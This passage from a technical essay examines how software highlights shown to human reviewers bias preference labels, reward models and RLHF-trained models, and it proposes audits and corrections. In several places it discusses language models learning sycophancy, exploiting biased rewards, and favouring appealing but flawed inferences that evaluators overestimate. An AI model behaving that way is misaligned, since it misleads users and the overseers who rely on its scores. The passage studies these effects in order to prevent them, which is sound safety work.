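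The reward model must also be able to tell the two kinds of flaw apart. If it could detect only that an answer had a flaw, it would learn a single penalty from the overall accuracy of 86%, which is ln(0.86/0.14), or 1.82. That penalty would be larger than the one for bad inferences without highlights. A reward model could plausibly tell errors in dates from errors in causal claims, which look very different on the page, but two kinds of wrong figure would probably be harder to distinguish.

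Labels from reviewers who worked without highlights dilute the effect. If half of the labels came from such reviewers, the clean answer would beat the bad inference 75% of the time, and an appeal worth 1.0 would no longer offset the resulting penalty of 1.10. In this example, the appeal would outweigh the penalty only if reviewers made more than about 69% of the labels with highlights.

Finally, the example assumes that the flaw's appeal and penalty add together, and that the reward model learned the appeal from other pairs, in which confident claims won. In that case, reviewers who miss the flaw would probably favour the confident answer rather than guess, so bad inferences would win more often than the table shows.

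### How reward models pick up the habits in their data

Several studies have examined whether skewed labels lead to skewed scores. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at five features that can make an answer seem better than it is: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, changing as little else as possible, and then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority choice of three people.

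On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time about jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time about list formatting.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from these reward models' training data. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference compared with the reward models' strong one. This suggests that training can exaggerate a small skew, but the evidence is correlational. The reward models could have acquired some of these preferences from the language models they started as, or from other features that tend to appear alongside jargon.

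A further experiment gives better evidence that labels matter. The researchers trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose slightly for structure and flattery. New labels can therefore change a reward model's preferences, whatever caused those preferences.

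Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. A highlighter that marks checkable claims could add to this advantage, since a vague answer contains few such claims.

Very few labels may be enough to bias a reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that adding less than 1% of biased data with particular formatting patterns significantly influenced a reward model. Formatting is easy to detect, so few biases would be easier for a model to learn.

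In the clearest causal test, Ferrara and colleagues planted a known bias in the labels. They ended each answer with a signature and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured names that suggested a woman. The bias was about 1.0 in log-odds, so an annotator choosing between two otherwise equal answers would pick the one with a woman's name about 73% of the time. The researchers then trained language models on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the language model's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model. After this training, a small model signed with a woman's name 96% of the time, up from about 50%.

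The annotators in that experiment followed the same kind of formula as the one with g, but with a name in place of the highlights. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can learn a bias of this form when annotators share it, but not that highlights cause such a bias in real reviewers.

Highlighters built on language models could introduce their own preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes reward models trained on data that people and AI curated together, reports strong annotation bias in different language models. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Google's Gemma labelled answers according to the written principles for Anthropic's Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), but the reward model fitted to Gemma's labels still rewarded it.

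### How training amplifies the bias

A small error in the reward can have a large effect on what a language model writes. Developers usually train the model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of that penalty, training ideally multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The lower λ is, the more strongly the reward affects these probabilities.

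Suppose the original model makes the bad inference in 10% of its answers to a question, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The table shows how often the trained model would make that inference, using the net rewards from the worked example.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model from labels without highlights | 7% | 0.2% |
| Reward model from labels with highlights | 11% | 34% |

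Nishimori and colleagues used a value of 0.1 in their language-model experiments. With highlights, at that setting, a wrong date with the same appeal would almost disappear, while the bad inference would become more than three times as common as before training. The language model would make more mistakes than if its reviewers had worked without highlights, even though the highlights made their labels more accurate. Real training doesn't reach this ideal result, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

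*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same process for any unwanted behaviour. It proves that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the original model's answers with that behaviour have a higher average value of exp(reward/λ) than its answers without it. Under weak optimisation, this reduces to comparing average rewards. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the average and reverse the direction of the change. The effect is small if the original model hardly ever shows the behaviour.

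One test of the prediction used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged an earlier answer. For each question, public reward models scored 64 generated answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user received a higher average reward than the corrections.

The next experiment used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Generating more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. In the worked example, optimisation would likewise remove wrong dates but increase bad inferences because of the highlighter.

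The experiment began with existing reward models, so it supports the claim that a biased reward changes behaviour, but not that biased labels produce a biased reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) makes a related theoretical argument that when evaluators see only part of what an AI did, RLHF can favour behaviour they overestimate.

The problem won't show up in the reward model's own scores. Wu used reward models trained on flipped labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, yet the corrupted reward model's scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. Highlights wouldn't destroy the signal like this, but a language model that had learned to make appealing bad inferences would also earn steadily higher scores.

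Training doesn't amplify every bias equally. Ferrara and colleagues also used 30,847 judgements from 227 real annotators, who favoured longer answers and answers with formatting about equally. After DPO, a small model's answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The share of answers with formatting rose only from 58% to 62%, which was within the variation between training runs. The model's implicit reward had still learned some of the formatting bias, because it predicted annotators' choices better when only one answer had formatting. A penalty learned from highlights could likewise affect the reward without visibly changing what the model writes.

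*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples in which DPO on an ordinary reward model's labels increased length, bold text and the number of paragraphs, all of which are easy for a language model to produce. Bad but appealing inferences may be harder to learn to make, or may depend more on the question.

### No direct test of the full chain

No published experiment appears to have traced the effect of machine-generated text highlights through to a trained reward model. The claim that highlights bias reward models is therefore an inference from separate studies of people, labels and training.

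The game experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues comes closest to testing how highlights affect a reward model, because it covered both what people were shown and the reward function learned from their feedback. But the numbers it displayed were correct, and they described a whole path instead of drawing attention to part of it. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* trains language models on highlighted text, but people placed those highlights to record their own judgements.

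The first step in this argument is the weakest, because nobody has measured how much less often reviewers comparing two AI answers notice a flaw when it is unmarked (g for preference labels). It's also unclear how well reward models can predict a highlighter's misses from the text. They could predict them easily if the highlighter always missed causal claims, but not if its misses followed no pattern.

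## Choosing what to highlight and when to show it

A team that shows highlights has to choose how many passages to mark, when the marks appear, what to tell reviewers about them, what an unmarked passage means, and how to handle two answers shown side by side. Researchers have tested the first three choices mainly on medical images, and the last two hardly at all.

### How many passages to mark

A highlighter typically scores each passage for how likely it is to contain a flaw, and marks those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more flaws but adds false marks. Zheng, Leader and colleagues (2004), in *Computer-aided detection schemes*, measured this trade-off for a mammography program on 500 cases of four images each. A cancerous mass was present in 300 of the cases. At one threshold, the program marked 79% of the masses and made 0.4 false marks per image. At its most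 sensitive threshold, it marked 97% and made 3.3 false marks per image. Moving from the first threshold to the second would catch 54 more masses and add about 5,800 false marks, or more than 100 for each extra mass.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a passage has probability p of being a flaw, and that marking it brings a benefit B if it is one and a cost C if it isn't. The mark is worth placing when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

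p > C / (B + C)

The single-feature results from the British mammography trial give rough values for B (0.057, the gain and the loss added together) and C (0.049, the effect of a false mark). If a missed flaw and a false alarm are equally bad, the software should mark anything with a probability above 0.46. If a missed flaw is four times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.18.

This formula treats each mark separately, but marks also affect how people read everything else. In the experiment with seven radiologists mentioned earlier, Zheng and colleagues varied both kinds of error (*Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, 2001). The marks covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The most accurate marks (90% and 0.5) significantly improved the radiologists' performance, and performance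 fell as the marks got worse. False marks harmed the detection of masses more, and missing marks harmed the detection of calcifications more.

Marks may influence even a reader who ignores them. *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) describes one radiologist who ignored every marked region and searched only the rest of the image. This radiologist found 76% of the abnormalities in images without marks, but only 43% to 60% of the unmarked abnormalities in images with marks. The unmarked abnormalities may have been harder to find than average, which would exaggerate the drop. But raising the number of false marks from 0.5 to 2 per image also made the radiologist miss more abnormalities, and that change need not affect which abnormalities were unmarked.

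Capping the number of marks per case can reduce false marks. When Zheng, Leader and colleagues limited mammogram software to two marks per case, false marks fell from 0.4 to 0.21 per image, while the number of masses found fell only from 237 to 220. Lowering the threshold for a mark while keeping the cap brought the number found back to 237, with only 0.3 false marks per image. They tested the software without readers. A cap also suits mammograms better than text, because a woman rarely has several cancers, while an AI answer can easily have five flaws, three of which would go unmarked under a cap of two.

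Extra marks also take time. In *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020) timed ten radiologists on 1,832 routine mammograms. Each additional mark went with a 4.35% longer reading, even after they adjusted for the number of images, breast density and the radiologist's conclusion. At that rate, ten marks would add about 53%. The researchers had suspected that radiologists ignore marks when there are many, but found no sign of this. Marks can still save time overall. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, one group's average time for a set of images fell from 127 minutes to 104 with CAD.

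Some highlighters use size or shading to show the software's confidence. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), readers recalled 94% of cancers with a large mark for a mass and 71% of those with a small one. For normal cases, the figures were 10% and 5%. This doesn't prove that size influenced readers, because the software draws larger marks on more suspicious areas, which they might have recalled anyway. If size did influence them, a large false mark would be harder to dismiss than a small one.

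A sensible starting point is to mark few passages and set the threshold high enough that most marks fall on real flaws. The only evidence for this comes from images. Zouhar and colleagues deliberately chose a translation checker that marked too much, but they didn't compare it with a more selective one.

A high threshold isn't always right, even for images. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software made about 2.8 marks per case. With the marks, 19 radiologists made 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false ones. About two false alarms for each extra correct recall may be acceptable when a false alarm takes a reviewer only a minute to check.

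### When to show the marks

Marks can appear with the answer, after the reviewer has made a first judgement, or only when the reviewer asks for them. According to Kunar, American regulators require radiologists to read a mammogram unaided before they turn on computer-aided detection (CAD). Kunar tested all three options on students trained to spot cancers. In each condition the students viewed 1,000 images, 10% of which contained a cancer. The software marked the correct place on 60% of the cancers, the wrong place on 20% and nothing on the other 20%.

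Students who answered first and then saw the marks missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the marks appeared from the start, and made no more false alarms. The benefit came from images where the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was correct, students who had answered first missed more cancers (11% against 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first decision. Timing made no significant difference to cancers on images without any marks, so answering first may do little to keep people from being reassured when nothing is marked.

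These results need some caution, because a standard measure of how well people tell cancers from normal tissue did not differ overall between the two conditions. Du-Crow and colleagues also found, using eye-tracking, that readers who expected marks to appear later looked at less of the image on their first search. In Kunar's experiment, the second look evidently more than made up for any such effect.

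When students had to request marks, they missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when marks appeared automatically, but they made fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). They requested marks on only 34% of images.

A Dutch system had better results with a different kind of request. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, readers could click on any spot that worried them. If the software had found something there, it outlined the area and showed a suspicion score. It showed marks only where readers clicked. Nine readers, four of them radiologists, read 120 cases with and without the system. Forty of the cases had cancers that screening had missed. At false recall rates of up to 10%, the average share of cancers the readers located rose from 25.1% without the system to 34.8% with it. Reading time hardly changed, from 84.7 to 85.9 seconds per case.

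The researchers set a low threshold, which made two false marks available per normal image, because they expected readers never to see many of them. Readers left half of the false marks unopened, but only 12% of the correct ones. But the radiologists gained much less than the other readers, from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of them did worse.

Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, then compared this system with ordinary marks that appeared after an unaided reading. Twelve readers read 200 cases. Their score for locating cancers at low false-alarm rates was 0.57 unaided and 0.62 with the click system, while ordinary marks made no difference.

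The two kinds of request probably help with different problems. Kunar's students chose whether to see all the marks on an image they had already judged. The Dutch readers asked about a single spot while they were still judging it. Their system can help a reviewer interpret a suspicious passage, but it can't point out a flaw the reviewer never noticed. The system also showed a score, so the study didn't test highlighting alone. Nobody appears to have tried the system on text.

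The Dutch study also suggests that a project may not need to show marks at all. The researchers averaged the suspicion scores from the readers' unaided findings with the software's scores. This method located 32.9% of the cancers, not significantly fewer than the 34.8% located with the click system, and for the four radiologists it located more (32.7% against 29.3%). A labelling project could similarly have reviewers list and rate flaws unaided, then combine their ratings with the software's. The software could then no longer steer what reviewers noticed, although the combined label would still contain the software's errors.

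Experiments with suggested answers give more support for making people think first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call the last three designs cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt a quick decision so that people think it through.

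| Ingredient chosen correctly | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did about 5 points worse with these designs when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%). Kunar's students had a similar drop in accuracy on correctly marked cancers. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

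People also tended to prefer and trust the designs where they over-relied most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and make people perform worse.

More recent results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had likewise found that only people who enjoy such thinking improved significantly on the full task of choosing both ingredients.

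For labels about accuracy, the best-supported choice is to ask reviewers for a first answer before showing them the highlights. The evidence comes from images and from questions with a right answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most research on over-reliance has this limitation, so we know less about choices between two answers that differ in tone or style.

### Whether warnings help

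Mild warnings that the software makes mistakes seem to have little effect. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments with 40 people each, again using students and mammograms. In the first experiment, half the participants read that the marks greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the marks could make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups made similar numbers of mistakes.

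The second experiment used much stronger messages. One group read that the marks were often incorrect and should be ignored, while the other read that they should use the marks. When a mark was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers and made fewer false alarms. It did not miss significantly more of the correctly marked cancers. In the third experiment, the researchers reduced the share of images with a cancer from 50% to 10%. The warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses.

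These experiments had no group without a message, so some of the difference may come from the encouragement making one group more reliant, rather than from the warning making the other less so. The warning also made no significant difference to the detection of cancers on images without marks, the closest match to an answer the highlighter has wrongly left blank. There is also little reason for a project to show highlights if it tells reviewers to ignore them.

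Warnings also failed to prevent over-reliance in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. A more specific message, such as "This tool catches most wrong dates but misses most faulty reasoning," might work better because reviewers would know where to look harder. But nobody seems to have tested one, and to write it, a team would first need to measure how often its highlighter misses each type of flaw.

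### What an unmarked passage means

Most screens don't show why a passage is unmarked. The software may have checked it and found nothing, found something but scored it below the threshold, already reached its limit on highlights, or failed to find a source. It also may not check that kind of statement.

In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, NHS readers used an AI that scored regions from 0 to 100 and marked only those scoring 10 or more, according to AuntMinnie. An image without marks therefore meant only that no region had reached 10, and did not establish that the breast was normal. Stephen Taplin, who ran an earlier CAD experiment, told Patient Care Online that radiologists may have been deferring to the software when it left a visible lesion unmarked.

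An interface could distinguish these cases. In the penicillin answer, a fact-checking tool might mark "1938", leave the sentence about the hospital unmarked, and put a dotted line under "Penicillin therefore accounts for all of that fall" with the note "reasoning not checked". The note would draw the reviewer's attention to that sentence, which they might otherwise neglect because of the mark on the date.

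Labelling what the software hasn't checked is probably safer than labelling what it has. A green tick on every checked sentence could make an answer look more reliable than it is, as the coloured facts did for the students in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. But reviewers might start to ignore "not checked" labels if there are too many. If a tool caps the number of marks, it should show how many more passages scored above the threshold. These suggestions are based on how readers treated blank mammograms, and none of the text or image experiments described here tested them.

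### Treating both answers alike

Screening offers no guidance on comparing two answers. When reviewers choose between them, the highlighter should check both for the same kinds of flaw, using the same model, threshold and sources. If the highlighter fails to process one answer, the tool should hide the marks on the other. Otherwise the unchecked answer would look clean beside the marked one.

The same settings can affect answers unequally, partly because longer answers get more false marks. Suppose the software falsely marks 5% of sound sentences. A flawless 20-sentence answer would get one false mark on average, and a flawless 5-sentence answer would get 0.25. If each mark lowers an answer's appeal by 0.3, as in the earlier example, reviewers would choose the longer answer about 44% of the time instead of 50%. A higher threshold reduces this bias by reducing false marks.

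It is better to apply the same threshold to both answers and let the number of marks differ than to give each answer the same number. If A has four flaws and B has one, a limit of one mark per answer would make them look equally bad. Even with a shared threshold, the highlighter may detect one model's typical errors more easily than another's, and no display setting can correct that. These recommendations rest on reasoning and arithmetic, not on any experiment with images or text.

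### A worked design for a fact-checking comparison

Suppose a team wants to know which of the two penicillin answers is more accurate, and a reviewer needs 180 seconds to compare them unaided. The procedure could run as follows:

1. The reviewer reads both answers without marks and chooses one.
2. The tool shows its marks on both answers, using one threshold that gives about four marks per pair. It also labels any reasoning it hasn't checked.
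3. Clicking on a mark opens a quotation from a source. The tool gives no verdict, because verdicts caused over-reliance in the DeepMind experiment.
4. The reviewer keeps or changes the choice, and the tool saves both versions.

A reviewer who first preferred A for its detail would see the mark on "1938", open a quotation that gives 1928, and notice that the tool hasn't checked the last sentence. B's date would have no mark, because the tool had checked it against the same source.

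The table shows the estimated time each choice adds to the 180 seconds. The first two rows are based on applying findings from mammography to text, and the next two are assumptions, so a team should replace them with its own timings.

| Choice | Added time per pair | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Four marks | 33 s | 4.35% per mark, from Schwartz and colleagues |
| A first answer before the marks | 0–41 s | See below |
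| Opening two quotations | 30 s | Assumed 15 s each |
| Rereading unchecked reasoning | 10 s | Assumed |
| A specific warning | Under 1 s | 30 s once per 100 pairs |
| Checking both answers alike | None for the reviewer | The software runs on both answers |

The range for the first answer reflects two different results. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), radiologists who had to make a provisional decision before seeing an AI's output took no longer overall. The students in Kunar's study spent about 41% as long on their second look as on their first. At that ratio, the second look here would take 74 seconds, 41 seconds more than the marks alone.

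The pair would take about 253 to 294 seconds in total, so a reviewer who could compare 20 pairs an hour unaided would manage 12 to 14. If the highlights were shown immediately, the same pair would take between 101 and 162 seconds, assuming the 10% to 44% reduction found in the text experiments where highlights saved time. The slower procedure therefore makes sense only if the team values the accuracy of its labels more than their number.

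Removing the quotations would in theory save 30 seconds, but the reviewer would then have to look up the date or trust the mark. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. A quotation that includes the correct year lets the reviewer check the mark with less effort than looking up the date.

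## Measuring and correcting the effect in a labelling project

The software that shows highlights can also leave them out at random, so a team can test their effect on its own reviewers during ordinary work. The basic audit has five steps:

1. Before starting, the team writes down which flaws it expects the highlighter to miss, and how large an effect would make it change or remove the highlights.
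2. The highlighter processes every pair of answers. For a random 10% of pairs, the tool saves the marks but doesn't display them.
3. The team mixes in pairs with known flaws, leaves some of those flaws unmarked, and places some false marks on sound passages.
4. For every pair, the tool logs the marks the highlighter proposed, the marks the reviewer saw, when they appeared, the time taken and the choice.
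5. The team compares pairs with and without highlights, separately for marked flaws, unmarked flaws and false marks.

With the saved marks, a team can identify the flaws that the highlighter missed and compare how often reviewers notice them with the display on and with it off. This is fairer than comparing marked flaws with unmarked ones, which would mostly measure how hard the flaws are to find, because highlighters tend to find the easier ones.

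When highlights are withheld on a pair, the tool should tell the reviewer that they are off. Otherwise the reviewer may think the software found nothing and do worse than somebody who never had it, which would make the audit understate the harm.

Habits formed with highlights can also carry over to items without them. In the letter-search experiment, people who had learned to trust the circles searched quickly even when no circle appeared. A small group of reviewers who never see highlights would show whether this is happening. Schroeder and colleagues used a separate unaided group in their experiment with suggested labels.

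### Planting flaws

Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Real weapons in baggage are rare, so many airports project stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the scans of passengers' bags. This trains screeners and identifies those who miss too much. But Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

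Planted flaws in text can have the same problem, as the squirrels did in the translation experiment. They should resemble the mistakes the model makes. A team can test this by asking a few reviewers to guess which answers contain planted flaws. If the reviewers guess much better than chance, the flaws need rewriting.

The team makes a planted pair by taking an answer that an expert has checked and adding one flaw to a copy. It then runs the highlighter on both versions. If the highlighter marks the flaw, the tool can show that mark to some reviewers and hide it from others, leaving any other marks in place. A third group sees the pair without highlights. Since all three groups see the same flaw, differences in how often they notice it come from the display or from chance.

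The team should remove correct marks only rarely. If reviewers see the highlighter miss far more flaws than usual, they may trust it less, and the audit would then be testing a worse tool than the one in daily use. The audit should also include flaws that the highlighter misses on its own, since these may differ from the flaws whose marks the team removes.

False marks work best on passages that have nothing wrong with them but scored just below the highlighter's threshold, because these look more like its real mistakes than random words do. Planted pairs should stay out of the training data unless the team replaces the reviewers' choices with the known answers.

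### What averages can hide

Suppose reviewers without highlights notice 60% of flaws, and the highlighter marks 70% of flaws. With highlights, reviewers notice more of the marked flaws and fewer of the unmarked ones. The numbers in this table are invented, except the 10% time saving, which matches the translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues.

| | Highlights off | Highlights on |
|---|---|---|
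| Flaws the highlighter marks | 60% noticed | 75% noticed |
| Flaws the highlighter misses | 60% noticed | 50% noticed |
| All flaws | 60% noticed | 67.5% noticed |
| Two reviewers agree about a flaw | 52% | 59% |
| Time per pair | 180 s | 162 s |

The highlights made reviewers more accurate, more consistent and faster, but they also raised the share of unmarked flaws that reviewers miss from two-fifths to half. A manager who saw only the last three rows would see the improvements but not this increase.

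The agreement figures come from the formula p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability that each reviewer notices a flaw. The formula gives the probability that two independent reviewers both notice the flaw or both miss it. Agreement is lowest when p is one half and rises as p falls below that, because more pairs of reviewers miss the flaw. If only 20% of reviewers noticed an unmarked flaw, two reviewers would agree about it 68% of the time, mostly because both had missed it.

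The team should report how often reviewers reject a sound passage when it is falsely marked and when it is unmarked. It should also break down each result by reviewer skill, because marks may have harmed the strongest mammogram readers most. The team should use separate items to rank reviewers and to measure the effect, to avoid the regression to the mean that may have affected the mammography result.

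The withheld pairs also provide an estimate of g, the amount that each mark takes off an answer's appeal. Take the pairs in which answer A has one more mark than answer B. If reviewers choose A 45% of the time with highlights off and 38% with them on, then:

g = ln(0.45/0.55) − ln(0.38/0.62) ≈ 0.29

This estimate is slightly too low if the pairs differ a lot in quality, because averaging over easy and hard choices shrinks the gap. A regression that includes each pair's quality would correct for that.

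### How many judgements the audit needs

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a standard formula for comparing two proportions. The number of judgements needed in each group is:

m = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of flaws that reviewers notice in the two groups. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The last bracket, called the design effect, accounts for the similarity between one person's judgements, where n is the number of items each reviewer judges and ρ is the correlation between those judgements.

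If the judgements are independent, the design effect is 1. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% then takes 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 judgements in each group. If each reviewer judges 20 items and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so each group needs about 750 judgements, or 38 reviewers.

That larger figure applies when a reviewer works entirely with highlights or entirely without them. If each reviewer does half of the items each way, the correlation helps instead, because every reviewer serves as their own comparison. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, cover both cases with one formula, which they derived for medical trials at several hospitals:

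design effect = 1 + (S − 1)ρ

S measures how unevenly the two conditions are spread over the hospitals, or here the reviewers. When each reviewer sees only one condition, S equals the number of items per reviewer and the design effect is again 1.95. When every reviewer splits their items equally between the conditions, S is 0 and the design effect is 1 − ρ, or 0.95. The audit then needs about 366 judgements in each condition, which 37 reviewers could supply instead of 76. At 180 seconds each, the 732 judgements would take about 37 hours.

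The saving is approximate, because Vierron and Giraudeau worked with continuous measurements instead of yes-or-no outcomes. Their model also assumes that highlights affect every reviewer equally. If the effect varies a lot from person to person, the audit needs more reviewers.

Smaller effects need far more data. The last row of this table uses the fall for single features in the British mammography trial.

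| Fall in flaws noticed | Independent judgements | One condition per reviewer | Both conditions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 750 | 366 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,530 | 2,980 | 1,450 |
| 60% to 56.3% | 2,790 | 5,430 | 2,650 |

These figures are the number of judgements needed per group for one type of flaw. Marked flaws and false marks each need a separate set of judgements. Testing whether strong and weak reviewers react differently to the highlights takes about four times as many judgements, if the difference between them is as large as the main effect.

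The figures also assume that the team knows whether a reviewer noticed the flaw, which a preference label doesn't record. If reviewers only choose between a flawed answer and its clean copy, and guess when they miss the flaw, a fall from 60% to 50% in flaws noticed becomes a fall from 80% to 75% in correct choices. Detecting that takes about 1,090 independent judgements per group instead of 385. Asking reviewers to point out the flaw requires far fewer judgements, but it may also make them search harder than usual, so the team should ask only after reviewers have chosen, and only on a few pairs.

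Rutterford and colleagues warn that estimates of ρ are often very uncertain. If ρ were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the audit with one condition per reviewer would need about 1,115 judgements in each group instead of 750. The audit would also need more judgements if some reviewers did far more items than others. The formula doesn't account for repeated use of the same flaw, either. If 385 people judged the same five flaws, the result would be weak evidence about other flaws.

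### A comparison with an audit of raters' stress

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk designed an audit for a harder problem, which is finding out whether stress changes what raters prefer. Developers seldom record raters' stress, and deliberately causing it would raise ethical problems. The audit would therefore use indirect signs, such as the share of distressing prompts in a rater's recent work, the length of a session, and sudden changes in labels after new instructions. The planned pilot would look for a warm, validating style in public models' answers. It would test whether the measurements work, but couldn't show that stress caused the style.

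A highlight audit can establish cause much more directly, because the team knows what each reviewer saw and can change it at random. But it could still use several of their precautions. They wrote down five predictions in advance, along with the size of effect that would count. Before using a measure that depends on classifying text, they require it to match independent human coding with a Cohen's kappa above 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In a highlight audit, two people could independently judge whether a reviewer's comment identifies the planted flaw, and the team could require the same level of agreement between them.

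They also compare distressing prompts with neutral ones, where they expect little effect. A highlight audit can do a similar check using pairs of answers with the same number of marks. If each mark only makes an answer less appealing, preferences between these answers should stay the same. A change would suggest that reviewers are missing unmarked flaws, or that some marks matter more than others.

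Developers usually evaluate a reward model by testing whether it predicts labels that they kept out of training. If the same reviewers made those labels under the same conditions, the labels contain the same bias, and a reward model that has learned the bias will still pass. A project that uses highlights should therefore keep a set of test labels from people who worked without highlights.

### Fitting the marks, then removing them

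Once a team knows that highlights changed its labels, the simplest correction is to include the marks when fitting the reward model. The team models each answer's score with the earlier formula, r(y) − g h(y), where h(y) now counts only the marks that the reviewer saw. After training, the team scores answers with r(y) alone.

Search engines use the same method for clicks. People click the top results more often partly because they are at the top, so one network estimates how relevant a page is and another estimates the effect of its position. The system adds the two estimates during training and uses only the relevance estimate when ranking pages. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) investigates why this works less well as the search engine improves. If the best pages are always at the top, the clicks don't show whether people chose them for their quality or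 their position.

Highlights create the same difficulty when the marks nearly coincide with the real flaws. Suppose the highlighter marks every wrong date and nothing else, and reviewers' choices imply a penalty of 2.2 for a wrong date. The fit can assign the whole penalty to the date, to the mark, or to any mixture of the two. If it assigns the whole penalty to the mark, dropping g gives a reward model that doesn't penalise wrong dates.

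The solution in search is to show some of the same pages, or very similar ones, in different positions. Not every page has to move, as long as shared or similar pages link all the positions. For highlights, the pairs with randomly withheld highlights provide this link, because similar wrong dates then appear both with and without a highlight.

Even a few unmarked wrong dates make it possible in principle to estimate the penalty, but not precisely. Suppose 1,000 labels involve a wrong date and the highlighter marks 950 of them. If reviewers reject an unmarked wrong date 80% of the time, the other 50 labels give a penalty of 1.39, plus or minus 0.7. Withholding highlights from a random 10% of pairs raises the number of unmarked wrong dates to about 145 and narrows the margin to about 0.4. It also adds ordinary wrong dates to the sample, whereas the 50 that the highlighter missed may have been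 unusually hard to spot.

This correction assumes that every mark has the same effect. Hager and colleagues found in simulations that when such a model describes behaviour imperfectly, the way a search engine places its results can amplify the bias. They suggest reducing this amplification by giving some examples more weight. A highlighter could cause a similar problem if marks on dates influenced people more than marks on names.

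Dropping g can also remove something useful. Correct marks affect ratings partly by helping reviewers notice real errors, and r alone gives the weaker penalty they would have given without that help. If somebody has checked the marks, the team can fit separate terms for correct and false marks and drop only the term for false ones. Neither version makes up for reduced attention to unmarked flaws, since the formula adjusts only for the number of marks on each answer.

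### Correcting many labels with a few

A second approach uses a small set of labels made without highlights to correct a large set made with them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for combining many cheap labels from an AI judge with a few accurate ones from people. The method can be adapted by using labels made with highlights in place of the AI's and labels made without them in place of the human ones.

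Some pairs must have both kinds of label, preferably from different reviewers, since one person would remember the first choice. Let "loss" be the usual training penalty for a model that predicts a label badly. Then:

corrected loss = average loss on all aided labels − average of w × (loss on aided label − loss on unaided label)

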